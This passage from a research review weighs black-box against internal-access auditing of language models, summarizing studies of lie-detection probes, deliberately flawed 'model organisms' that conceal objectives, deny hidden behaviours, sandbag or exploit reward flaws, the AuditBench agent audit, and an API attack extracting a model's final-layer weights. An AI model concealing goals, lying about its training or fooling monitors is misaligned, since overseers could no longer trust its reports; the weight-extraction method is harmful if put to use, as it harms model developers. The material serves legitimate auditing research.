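Their example of sycophancy, the habit of pandering to a user's opinions, comes closest to character. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model changes its answers when the user mentions being conservative or liberal. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples in which the answers don't change. But if no classifier could tell from the activations which political leaning the user had mentioned, the model could not be adjusting its answers to it. The logic is sound, but a capable model almost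 certainly does represent what the user has just said, which means few models would pass this test.

In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a practising auditor of algorithms disagreed, arguing that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and that finding out why is a job for whoever fixes it. That auditor works from historical data on how a system treated real people rather than from invented inputs. This suits a hiring or medical algorithm with records of past decisions, but an outsider auditing a chatbot usually has no such records, and an unreleased model has no users yet. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur held that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, partly because a system's answers show how it would behave in practice, but they left open when an auditor needs more.

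### Trading access against data and compute

Cen returned to that question two years later in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The paper treats internal access as one of three resources an auditor might negotiate for, along with data (the number of queries) and compute (the size of the auditor's own detector). The detector is a probe, in this case a small neural network that takes in whatever the auditor can see and outputs a verdict.

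The researchers trained a separate probe for every combination of access level ℓ, number of queries n and number of probe parameters p, and tested it on held-out cases. P(ℓ, n, p) is the best score they reached with each combination. If P is the same for high access with few queries as for low access with many, the auditor can trade one for the other. At the lowest access level, the probe receives only the model's output. Higher levels add the numerical scores or log probabilities behind that output, then the activations of the hidden layers (the layers between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output and working back.

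They tried this on three tasks. One was to estimate a fairness gap:

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, where a gap is a difference between averages of the outputs. They then had probes estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. Internal access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, and larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap can be calculated from outputs alone. The rate at which a model flatters its users is also an average over its replies. An auditor measuring that rate would probably gain more from extra conversations than from activations, although these classifiers took only five numbers as input and are much simpler than a chatbot.

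Another task was to detect falsified responses. A developer could cheat on a questionnaire by secretly running the auditor's questions under a friendlier system prompt and returning those answers. Goyal and colleagues built a simple version of this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, the developer returned either the model's real response or its response to a different input. To make the substitution hard to spot, the researchers chose the nearest input that the model put in the opposite class with similar confidence.

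Probes that received only the model's predictions performed at chance, an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Adding the numerical score behind the prediction raised the average AUROC by 0.08. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The resulting average across all budgets was about 0.69, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains details of the input that later layers lose, so a mismatch with the auditor's query shows up there. The false activations in this test were real activations for the wrong input. A more determined developer might fabricate activations to fit the query, and Goyal and colleagues say catching this would take a more sophisticated probe and consistency checks across many samples.

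### Detecting lies told on instruction

The remaining task used four open-weight language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of truthful replies and lies. In each transcript, a user asks whether a statement is true, and a system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

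The table gives the average AUROC. The figure of 0.73 follows from the gain that Goyal and colleagues report for the extra transcripts.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with no activations and thirty times as many transcripts did nearly as well as one with a single layer. Averaged over all budgets, the last hidden layer added 0.13, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. If that held for other tasks, a developer could give an auditor most of the benefit by sharing one layer. But the gain varied a good deal between models. Probes that received only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so full access added 0.21 on Mistral and 0.08 on Gemma.

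These figures probably overstate the value of internal access, because the text-only auditor was weak. Its probe received only a compressed count of the tokens in each text, so it could not determine whether a statement was true. A judge model with the relevant facts could have caught many of the lies by checking the answers. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might do better with the same resources. They also suggest that the activation probes may have picked up traces of the system prompt instructing the model to lie. They cite earlier work by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, which found that internal deception probes only weakly outperform black-box ones.

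The probes also did badly on unfamiliar types of lie. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the type they had trained on and 0.67 on three new ones. In these, the model denies knowing something because the user has stated a harmful intention, chooses a different answer under similar pressure, or claims the opposite of its established self-description. On the changed answers, Llama's probe scored 0.49 and Mistral's 0.47, no better than guessing. Scores on these answers peaked when the probe had only log probabilities and fell as the researchers added hidden layers. More training data also tended to lower scores, probably because it fitted the probe more closely to one type of lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports an even lower AUROC of 0.374 for a standard probe on one set of lies about known facts. This is worse than chance, which means the probe tended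 to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

### Detecting lies learned in training

A model that lies because of its training is more worrying than one that lies because it was prompted to. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on both kinds in *Did you lie?*. They fine-tuned two Qwen models into 13 "model organisms" (deliberately flawed test models), each with a hidden behaviour such as inventing academic citations or underperforming at mathematics. These models reason openly about the behaviour before they answer, then deny it in the answer.

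Two of the four detectors were activation probes. Another used the log probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes/no questions, much like Sam and colleagues' follow-up method. The fourth was a judge model that read the reasoning and the reply. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so 0.5 is chance. When a prompt told the models to lie, the probes and the log-probability method had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained liars, the probes fell to 0.52 and 0.65 and the log-probability method to 0.50, while the judge scored 0.82.

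Part of the fall comes from the thresholds, which the researchers calibrated on ordinary chat. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and it fell only to 0.75 for both probes. An auditor with a few confirmed lies to calibrate on might therefore do somewhat better. Setting a threshold is delicate in general. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold code behind an earlier, widely cited probe, the share of lies it caught dropped from at least 96% to 73.2%.

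The judge also had an advantage, because it read the model's reasoning and the researchers had kept only replies whose reasoning showed clear signs of the hidden belief. An outsider auditing a closed model often can't see the raw reasoning.

Such models also may not be lying. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven earlier families of test models and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. A probe that detected no lie in those models may have been correct.

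Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results from stronger probes trained on about 163,000 transcripts. Their most flexible probe combined activations from six layers and many tokens. They tested it on Cooney and colleagues' seven types of hidden behaviour and one of their own. They asked each model whether it had a particular hidden goal, which was sometimes its own and sometimes another model's. The denial reads the same either way, but is a lie only if the goal is the model's own. With the reasoning removed, the probe distinguished lies from true denials with an AUROC of 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the eight models. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on two others and 0.63 on the last.

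No text-only judge could have done this from the denials alone, but in this test an auditor could have used token probabilities instead of activations. The researchers also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully, and compared the log probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its answer. Across the eight models, this score had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe, which used six layers of activations.

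An auditor with internal access still needs to test the model in the right context. Hollinsworth and colleagues' test model promotes a fictional cloud company only if the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. In that setting, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. When the system prompt identified a free user, the model made the same denial, but the probe flagged only 2% of cases. An auditor who tested only as a free user would have found nothing, even with access to the activations. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users may not "believe" that it has the goal.

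### Finding a behaviour nobody has named

In all of these tests, the auditor knew what to look for, but that wasn't the case in an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal that objective, then asked teams of people to find out what it was hiding. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and the training data found the objective, while the team with only API access did not.

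The game is weak evidence for the value of the weights because it varied access to the weights and to the training data together. A team with the training data might have found the objective by searching the data, without looking at any activations, and a developer could share the data without giving access to the internals. Separating the two effects would take one team with the weights but no data, and another with the data but only an API. Only one team was limited to the API, so luck or skill could also explain the result.

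AuditBench partly isolates the effect of internal access, because its auditor could use tools that read activations but could not see the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, encouraging emotional attachment and a secret preference for Russia's interests. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations, and half from synthetic documents describing a model that behaves that way. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, either by showing them good answers or by a stricter method that also penalized confessions.

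The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess matched the implanted behaviour. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tools were black-box ones in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts on the agent's behalf:

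- Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. It raised the success rate to 58.0%.
- User sampling has the model write the user's next message. It reached 53.2%.
- Prefilling forces the model to begin its reply with chosen words. It reached 51.6%.

Without the helper, these tools did no better than chat, and the agent often failed to use them. At least one of them needs more than ordinary chat access, since *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes sampling from a partly written user turn as a non-standard form of black-box access. A developer could therefore help outside auditors considerably by allowing non-standard sampling, without revealing any activations.

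User sampling may work partly because it reveals the training data indirectly. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. When it had to write user messages, it wrote ones that mentioned working there, which led the agent to identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the internal tools helped identify this behaviour.

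The five internal tools included steering and three ways of turning activations into words. On models with the milder training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the models had learned from documents, but made almost no difference if they had learned from example conversations. On models with the stricter training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points in the document group and 3.8 in the conversation group. The black-box tools also did poorly after the stricter training, and in the conversation group no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

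Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could find good evidence without helping the agent. In a model that cheats on coding tests, one internal tool identified features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, which misled the agent and cut its overall success rate to 22.3%. The researchers expect agents to make better use of the tools' evidence as they become more capable.

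### How the test models were built

How well an internal tool performs can also depend on how researchers built the model they tested it on. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models to make decisions by a hidden rule. When asked, some models explained the rule truthfully, some gave a false explanation, and some gave none. When the explanations were true, questioning the model matched or beat every internal method. When they were false or missing, gradient-based methods improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, while several popular tools gave no reliable benefit. A study that doesn't compare a tool with plain questioning can therefore overstate how much the tool helps.

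But the fine-tuning had damaged some of these models. In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 of the Pando models that gave no explanation, using the same rules and a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. On a test of chat quality, the originals scored 85.7% as high as the unmodified model. They had learned to output a single "yes" or "no", so an auditor who asked one for its reasons could get nothing back. The logit lens, a tool that converts activations into the words they make most likely, improved most on the models that regained the most general ability. It was one of the tools that had given no reliable benefit in the original study, and damage to the test models may partly explain why.

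Wang and colleagues then audited 163 models with a medical bias, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. All three of their internal tools helped the auditing agent find racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding age bias. Questioning alone worked best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. Less damaged models were not always easier to read. Among models with racial bias, an internal tool revealed more about those with better medical accuracy, but among models with gender bias, it revealed less about those with better chat quality.

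### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the text already settles the auditor's question. A model's activations *h* are a function of the text *x* and the weights *W*, or h = f_W(x). Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that if the transcript settles some fact *T*, then

I(T; z) ≤ I(T; h) ≤ I(T; x)

where *I* is the amount of information one thing carries about another, and *z* is an explanation of the activations in English. For such facts, activations can't tell an auditor anything that a perfect reader of the transcript would miss. Whether a reply flatters the user is mostly a fact of this type. Whether a model is lying about a hidden goal isn't, because two models can produce the same text from different weights. The same goes for swapped responses, since neither the query nor the answer reveals which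 input the model really received. Unstated evaluation awareness is another case where the text can leave the question open.

The auditor also needs a way to extract the information from the activations. Denamganaï gave two models a hint in some multiple-choice questions and tested whether an auditor could tell when the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe, which learns from labelled examples, could detect this from the activations. Tools that describe activations in words conveyed little about the hint's influence, and descriptions from one type of tool never mentioned the hint.

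The results may differ partly because Goyal and colleagues and Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes to answer a specific question, while the AuditBench agent received open-ended readouts and had to work out the question for itself. A trait direction is closer to a trained probe, because an auditor derives it from examples of a named trait. A character audit might therefore gain more from internal access than the AuditBench agent did, if the auditor knows which trait to measure. But it could also fail as the lie probes did. A direction derived from examples of a model flattering on request could miss flattery that a model picked up in training.

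### Lies and planted behaviours are not personality traits

None of these experiments measured a personality trait. The researchers could check their results because they had labels for which replies were lies and written descriptions of the planted behaviours. Warmth and honesty are matters of degree that show up across many conversations, and nobody has known correct answers to check those measurements against. The closest cases are AuditBench's models that flatter, promote themselves or encourage emotional attachment. The agent reliably identified those behaviours through ordinary chat because they appeared in the models' ordinary replies.

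No published study appears to have scored the same traits from models' internals and by questionnaire, then compared both scores with the models' later behaviour. Researchers would need that comparison to show that an internal readout measures character better than a questionnaire does. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) comes nearest. It derives a direction for each trait from contrasting prompts and scores the trait from the model's activations. Its scores were more stable than questionnaire scores when the wording or the role changed. This is an advantage, but stable scores can still predict behaviour poorly.

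Questionnaires look like a weak baseline for this comparison. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), giving models an agreeable persona reliably changed how they described themselves, but the sycophancy of their replies was only a weak and inconsistent sign of whether the persona was in use. An internal readout taken during ordinary conversation might do better. However, *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive personality directions from questionnaire prompts, trait descriptions or the final tokens of a response. A direction derived from questionnaire prompts may mostly capture how a model describes itself, and so share the questionnaire's weakness.

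The missing study would be fairly simple to design. For each model, a researcher would need a questionnaire score *Q* from balanced items, a readout *R* from one set of conversations, and a behaviour score *B* that human raters or a judge model assign to a separate set. Fitting

B = a + bQ + cR + error

would show whether the readout adds anything once the questionnaire score is known, because *c* would then be clearly different from zero. The main difficulty is comparing raw projections between models. The researcher could rescale each model's readouts using its own two reference means, or compare many fine-tuned versions of one model along a single direction.

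## What can researchers establish with open-weight models, and about which models?

A university group could run the missing comparison of questionnaires, readouts and later behaviour on an open-weight model without asking permission, but it could not do so on ChatGPT or Claude. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) found no closed model whose developer provides the internal states. Public knowledge about trait directions therefore comes almost entirely from models that people can download. An auditor of a closed model can probably use the methods and some broad patterns from that research, but cannot use its directions or scores.

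### What downloaded weights allow

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, derived directions for 53 traits in two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They steered each model along each direction at five strengths, and a judge model scored the replies from 0 to 100. They called a trait "natural" if the model scored at least 70 without steering and the strongest steering added no more than 10 points. They called it "steerable" if the model started below 70 and gained at least 10 points with steering. They called the rest "intractable", including traits the model refused to display.

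Steering had its largest effects on exaggeration, hallucination and flattery, which the models rarely showed by default. This is useful to an auditor because a questionnaire can't show how easily a model could be pushed into showing a trait. However, gpt-oss-20b was both the judge and one of the two models tested, so it was grading itself.

The same model refused to produce any examples of "evil" replies, so the researchers could not derive an "evil" direction from it by subtraction. They instead used AMORAL-GPT-OSS, a version that someone had fine-tuned to put completing the task ahead of honesty and consent and then published. They derived the direction from that version and added it to the original model, whose replies then received average evil scores of up to 62 out of 100, with a wide spread. With a closed model, an outsider would need the developer to supply such a version.

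Researchers can also trace how a trait develops if the developer publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They extracted usable directions for some traits after only 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet directions from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. Steering towards evil and flattery lost much of its effect only after the stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, which suggests that later training weakens such traits without removing them. The main findings also held on Apertus-8B, which has different training data.

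Most developers of open-weight models do not publish intermediate checkpoints or training data, so researchers can study the training history of only a few models. But anyone can rerun a published method on the same weights, and Lu and colleagues released the code for the Assistant Axis.

### Tools and hardware

Researchers can study a small model with one graphics processor (GPU). Zeng and colleagues spent an average of 9.6 hours per trait on a single Nvidia H100 for Qwen3-8B, so all 53 traits would take about three weeks. They spent most of that time trying 30 combinations of layer and steering strength. They also tested a shortcut that scores unsteered replies to 20 to 40 prompts and uses the scores to predict each trait's category. It agreed with the full procedure on 49 of 53 traits for Qwen and 46 of 52 for gpt-oss.

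Groups without enough hardware to run large open models can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project at Northeastern University backed by the US National Science Foundation. It lets researchers read and change the internals of open models remotely, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. Researchers register for a free NDIF key and write their experiments with the Python package NNsight. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) ran its experiments on models hosted by NDIF.

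Larger models need several machines. *vLLM-Lens*, a tool for reading and steering activations, ran its benchmark on Gemma 3 27B in about two minutes with two GPUs. The trillion-weight Kimi-K2.5 took four and a half minutes with sixteen GPUs. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights according to vLLM (2026), the software project that the tool extends. At one byte per weight, its weights alone would fill 35 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few university groups have that many available.

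Storage is a smaller problem for a character audit than for other interpretability work. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking took about 33 terabytes for 3 billion tokens, or 11 kilobytes per token. Goodfire needed that much to train a tool that finds features without being told what to look for. At the same rate, activations for the 1,200 replies behind one role in the Assistant Axis would take under 7 gigabytes if each reply were 500 tokens long, and a researcher who keeps a running average needs to store only one list of numbers.

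### How close open models are to closed ones

The strongest open-weight models of 2026 have come from China. Kimi K3 became the strongest of them in July, ahead of GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The figures on how far they trail closed models come mainly from government tests of hacking ability. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) reports a British analysis that found the gap had shrunk during the year. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still placed Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models.

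Neither result measures character. A future Kimi may match today's Claude at programming, but it won't acquire Claude's character, because each developer shapes character through its own later training. If most people use closed models, outsiders can study the internals only of models whose characters matter less to the public.

Published character research has also mostly used smaller open models. Lu and colleagues studied three, the largest their resources allowed, but none was a frontier model. All three use every weight for every token and ran without step-by-step reasoning. Kimi K3, by contrast, is a mixture of experts, which uses only a fraction of its weights for each token. The work on gpt-oss-20b, which does reason before answering, only partly addresses these differences.

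### What carries over between models

Researchers can't compare two models' directions number by number. Qwen 3 32B has 5,120 activations per token at each layer and Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192, and their activations have no shared order. Lu and colleagues instead calculated the cosine similarity between every role vector and each principal component within each model. They then correlated these values, called loadings, between models. A high correlation means that the component arranges roles such as ghost, lawyer and comedian in much the same way in both models.

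| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma 2 27B and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.56 | near zero |

The first component separates Assistant-like roles from fantastical ones in all three models. The third component runs roughly from empathetic to blunt in Qwen, from passionate to robotic in Llama, and from solitary to sociable pursuits in Gemma. Gemma may still have a direction for empathy, but an auditor would have to look for it separately by contrasting empathetic and cold replies.

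The shared component has no common scale across models, so a projection of 2.2 in Qwen has no equivalent in Llama. The models also respond differently when steered away from the Assistant. Qwen tends to invent a human life, Gemma tends to adopt nonhuman identities, and Llama does each equally often.

Other studies also found both similarities and differences between models. *Many Are My Names* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the Assistant shared 45, 27 and 34 internal features with its role-play personas at three layers, but only 0, 2 and 4 with characters in stories it wrote. The paper's main model, from another family, showed the same pattern with different numbers of features. Zeng and colleagues tested 17 clinician traits in Qwen and gpt-oss and found that the same six, including empathy and trustworthiness, were natural in both. Of 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen but only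 seven in gpt-oss, and steering most often worked best at layer 20 in one model and layer 15 in the other.

Directions transfer between versions of the same model, as the OLMo checkpoints and the borrowed "evil" direction show. For an unrelated model, researchers derive the direction again. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) does this for its deception direction in each further model, after checking which of the paper's questions that model can answer. An auditor with access to a closed model's activations could reasonably expect to find an Assistant-like axis, but would have to derive it from that model.

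### Reading a closed model's transcripts with an open one

Without access to a closed model's activations, an outsider can paste its replies into an open model and record the activations the open model computes while processing them. *AgentDecept* (2026) uses a version of this method, replaying the transcripts of tool-using agents through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and training probes on its activations to detect falsification, concealment and equivocation.

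The resulting score measures how the text looks to the second model. If *x* is the transcript and W_o the open model's weights, the activations are h_o = f(x; W_o). The closed model's weights affect them only through *x*. Provided the open model's weights carry no information of their own about the closed one, then for any fact *T* about the closed model's internal state

I(T; h_o) ≤ I(T; x)

This limit applies to every fact, whereas the similar limit in the last section, on a model's own activations, applied only to facts that the transcript settles. For example, if a closed model suspects a test and writes exactly what it would have written anyway, its own activations might reveal the suspicion, but the open model's activations can't.

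An experiment by Lu and colleagues illustrates the problem. They gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which had no training as an assistant, replies that the chat version had written in various roles. The top three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. The vectors for individual roles had similarities above 0.99, and the default Assistant again lay at one end of the first component. The researchers take this as a sign that models inherit these axes from pretraining. But the base model was processing text that the Assistant had written, so its activations reflected the character in that text rather than one the model had adopted.

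In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) found that monitors worked almost as well when the exact tokens were replayed through the same model as when they used its live internal state. They then trained monitors to detect when a user's hint had changed a model's answer, and varied the context in which the model reread the exchange. Monitors that used the original context reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 across four models. Changing the chat format or adding a system prompt while keeping the words lowered the scores by about 0.01 to 0.02, while paraphrasing the input lowered them to 0.87–0.91. The original context helped more on examples where rewording changed the model's behaviour. An outsider replaying a closed model's transcript usually lacks the model's weights, hidden system prompt and raw reasoning.

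Direct tests using a different model as the reader have given better results than the argument might suggest, mainly on questions that can be answered from the text. *Sightline* (2026) used one model to work out which parts of a prompt had influenced another model's output. Across twelve pairs of models, the reader's accuracy was on average 0.4 percentage points lower than the writing model achieved from its own internals, and within 4.2 points of it for every pair.

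Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) explain how such results can mislead in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Overall, the other model's activations worked about as well. But the two models were right or wrong together on roughly 80% of factual questions, so a probe could succeed by predicting whether the other model would be right. On factual questions where only one model was right, a model's own activations did better by about 5%. In mathematics, they had no advantage even on questions where the models differed. Auditors of character often want to know how one model differs from others, and a substitute model is least reliable for studying those differences.

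*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, tested more directly whether open models can substitute for closed ones. It compared open models with GPT and Gemini models on yes/no questions about a passage. The researchers measured the log-odds of each model's answer, which is the difference between the log probabilities of the two options. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how the log-odds changed, to see which sentences the answer depended on. The median r² between open and closed models, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.67 for the answers and 0.40 for the effects of deleting sentences. Much of the agreement on answers came from both models answering correctly.

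The best substitute for GPT-4o was Qwen 2.5-14B. On the third of prompts where Qwen relied most heavily on one sentence, it identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for simple word overlap. On the remaining prompts, Qwen's rate was 47%. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure how well a substitute works instead of assuming that it does. They couldn't measure this for the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't give users log probabilities.

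None of these tests scored a character trait, and no published study appears to have done so. A researcher could run such a test with two open models. The first would write replies, both would score them using their own trait directions, and the researcher would check whether the second model's scores matched the first's, especially where the two models behave differently. Until someone does this, an auditor should treat an open model's readout of Claude's replies as another judge's opinion of the text, and check whether it performs better than a judge model that only reads the replies.

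### An audit covers one version

Anyone who downloads a model can change its character and publish the result, as the creator of AMORAL-GPT-OSS did. An audit of gpt-oss-20b is weak evidence about that version, even though the two share most of their training. A company that hosts an open model can also compress the weights or add its own system prompt. Auditors should therefore publish a checksum, a short code that changes if any weight does, for the files they examined. Someone who runs the model themselves can check it against their own copy, but a customer of a hosting company has to trust the host about what it is running.

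An auditor who can download both the original model and the fine-tuned one can learn more than an auditor who has only the fine-tuned model. Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave strong traces in a model's activations, so subtracting the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same text can reveal what the new training was about.

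## Can auditors read activations without being given the weights?

A developer can let an auditor read a closed model's activations while keeping the weights on its own servers. Researchers call this kind of controlled use "structured access". Charnock and colleagues trace the idea to Shevlane (2022) and to Bucknall and Trager (2023), who studied what access outside researchers need.

A developer could offer a character readout in at least five ways. It could return activations, return only trait scores, run the auditor's code and its own model together in a secure enclave, let the auditor work on its premises, or run the auditor's written protocol itself. Each would reveal something about the model, but so do the output scores that some developers already sell.

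### What output scores reveal

Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. It computes the logits by multiplying its final list of activations *g*, which has *h* entries, by a matrix *W* with one row per token:

z = W g

The vocabulary is much larger than *h*, so the logits are highly redundant. Suppose a toy model had two final activations and four tokens, and the rows of *W* were (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). A prompt that produced the activations (1, 2) would get the logits (1, 2, 3, 0), and one that produced (3, 1) would get (3, 1, 4, 5). A third prompt might get (5, 5, 10, 5), which is twice the first list plus the second. Every further list would also be a weighted sum of the first two, so an outsider could conclude that the model has two final activations.

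The outsider would also know that the third prompt's activations are twice the first prompt's plus the second's, but not what the numbers are. For any invertible matrix *G*,

W g = (W G)(G⁻¹ g)

so a model with the matrix WG and the activations G⁻¹g would give identical scores. The outsider therefore recovers the last layer only up to a linear change of coordinates.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to commercial models. No API they knew of returned all the logits, but OpenAI's returned the five highest log probabilities and let callers add a bias *B* to tokens they chose. The researchers used a large bias to push four tokens into the top five alongside the model's usual favourite, *R*. If *y* is a returned log probability, then for each boosted token *i*

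z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Each query revealed four relative logits, and the researchers repeated this across the vocabulary and over many prompts. For under $20, they extracted the whole final matrix of OpenAI's small models ada and babbage and found that the models were 1,024 and 2,048 activations wide. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5, but OpenAI asked them not to publish those numbers. They estimated that extracting the full matrix of one version would cost under $2,000.

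OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive, using defences like those the researchers had suggested. These include refusing requests that combine a bias with log probabilities, and replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens. OpenAI had already stopped returning log probabilities for the tokens of the prompt, which would have made the attack cheaper.

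Adding noise to the logits gives only limited protection. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, tested this on a toy model with 64 final activations. The attack found the correct width even when the noise was as large as the logits, although the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise. The attack also can't easily recover weights below the last layer. In a second toy model, Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one such matrix without affecting any output, so no number of queries could reveal them.

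Output scores are therefore not sharply separate from activations. Someone with all the logits could find a trait direction in the last layer by subtracting one average activation from another. Khilar explains that the model's final normalization step lets them recover these activations up to a rotation. Their projections would then match the developer's, apart from a common scale, because rotating both the reply's activations and the direction leaves their dot product unchanged. The practical obstacle is the number of queries. At four scores per query, reading the final activations for a single token of a model 4,096 wide would take about 1,000. This would not reveal the middle layers, where Lu and colleagues usually took their readings.

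### An interface that returns activations

In the most direct design, the auditor sends a prompt and receives the reply along with activations from chosen layers. NDIF already offers this for open models. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) list NDIF and its NNsight package among the tools for evaluations that go beyond queries.

The auditor could carry out the whole Assistant Axis procedure this way and adjust it while running it. If a direction for flattery turned out to correlate with reply length, the auditor could look for a better layer or find the exact token where the projection jumps. If the interface also accepted changes to the activations, the auditor could steer the model.

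Sharing even a single list of activations reveals the model's width, which is the length of the list. The developer could hide the width with another of Carlini and colleagues' defences, which adds extra dimensions of noise to the final activations. They used it to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768. The padding would barely affect a trait direction, because random noise averages out over many replies.

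Activations from neighbouring layers reveal more about the weights than activations from a single layer. An outsider who had a layer's input and output for millions of tokens could train a copy of that layer on the pairs. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients could help an evaluator recover internal parameters. Returning activations from only one middle layer would make copying much harder, because the outsider would have to reproduce all the layers below it at once.

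Without the weights, the auditor has to trust that the activations came from the right model processing the auditor's text. The developer also sees every prompt, so it could train the model to look good on the test conversations. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) objects that most proposals for deeper access protect the developer's secrets and neglect the evaluator's.

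### An interface that returns only trait scores

A developer could keep the activations and give the auditor one number per reply, the projection of the reply's activations onto a direction that represents a trait. If the developer also chose the direction, the auditor would learn only how the model scores on the developer's own measure. It would be better to let the auditor define the trait by marking which replies show it and which don't. The developer would then derive the direction from the marked replies and return scores along it without revealing the direction itself.

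The auditor could still test the measure. They could define the direction with half of the marked replies and check whether the scores separate the other half. They could shuffle the marks, which should produce a direction that no longer separates the replies. They could also check whether the scores follow length or subject matter, because they have the text of every reply. The developer could run steering checks on request and return only the new text.

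Scores leak very little as long as the auditor can't request too many of them. In the three-number model used earlier to explain projection, an auditor who could choose any direction might ask for (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The scores would be 2, 5 and 1, which are the reply's complete activations. Defining directions by marking replies prevents such exact requests, but the width could still leak. If *V* holds the directions as columns and *H* holds the replies' mean activations, the table of scores is

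S = Vᵀ H

and its rank, the number of independent rows, can't exceed the model's width. With enough directions and replies, the auditor could find the width in the same way that Carlini and colleagues did.

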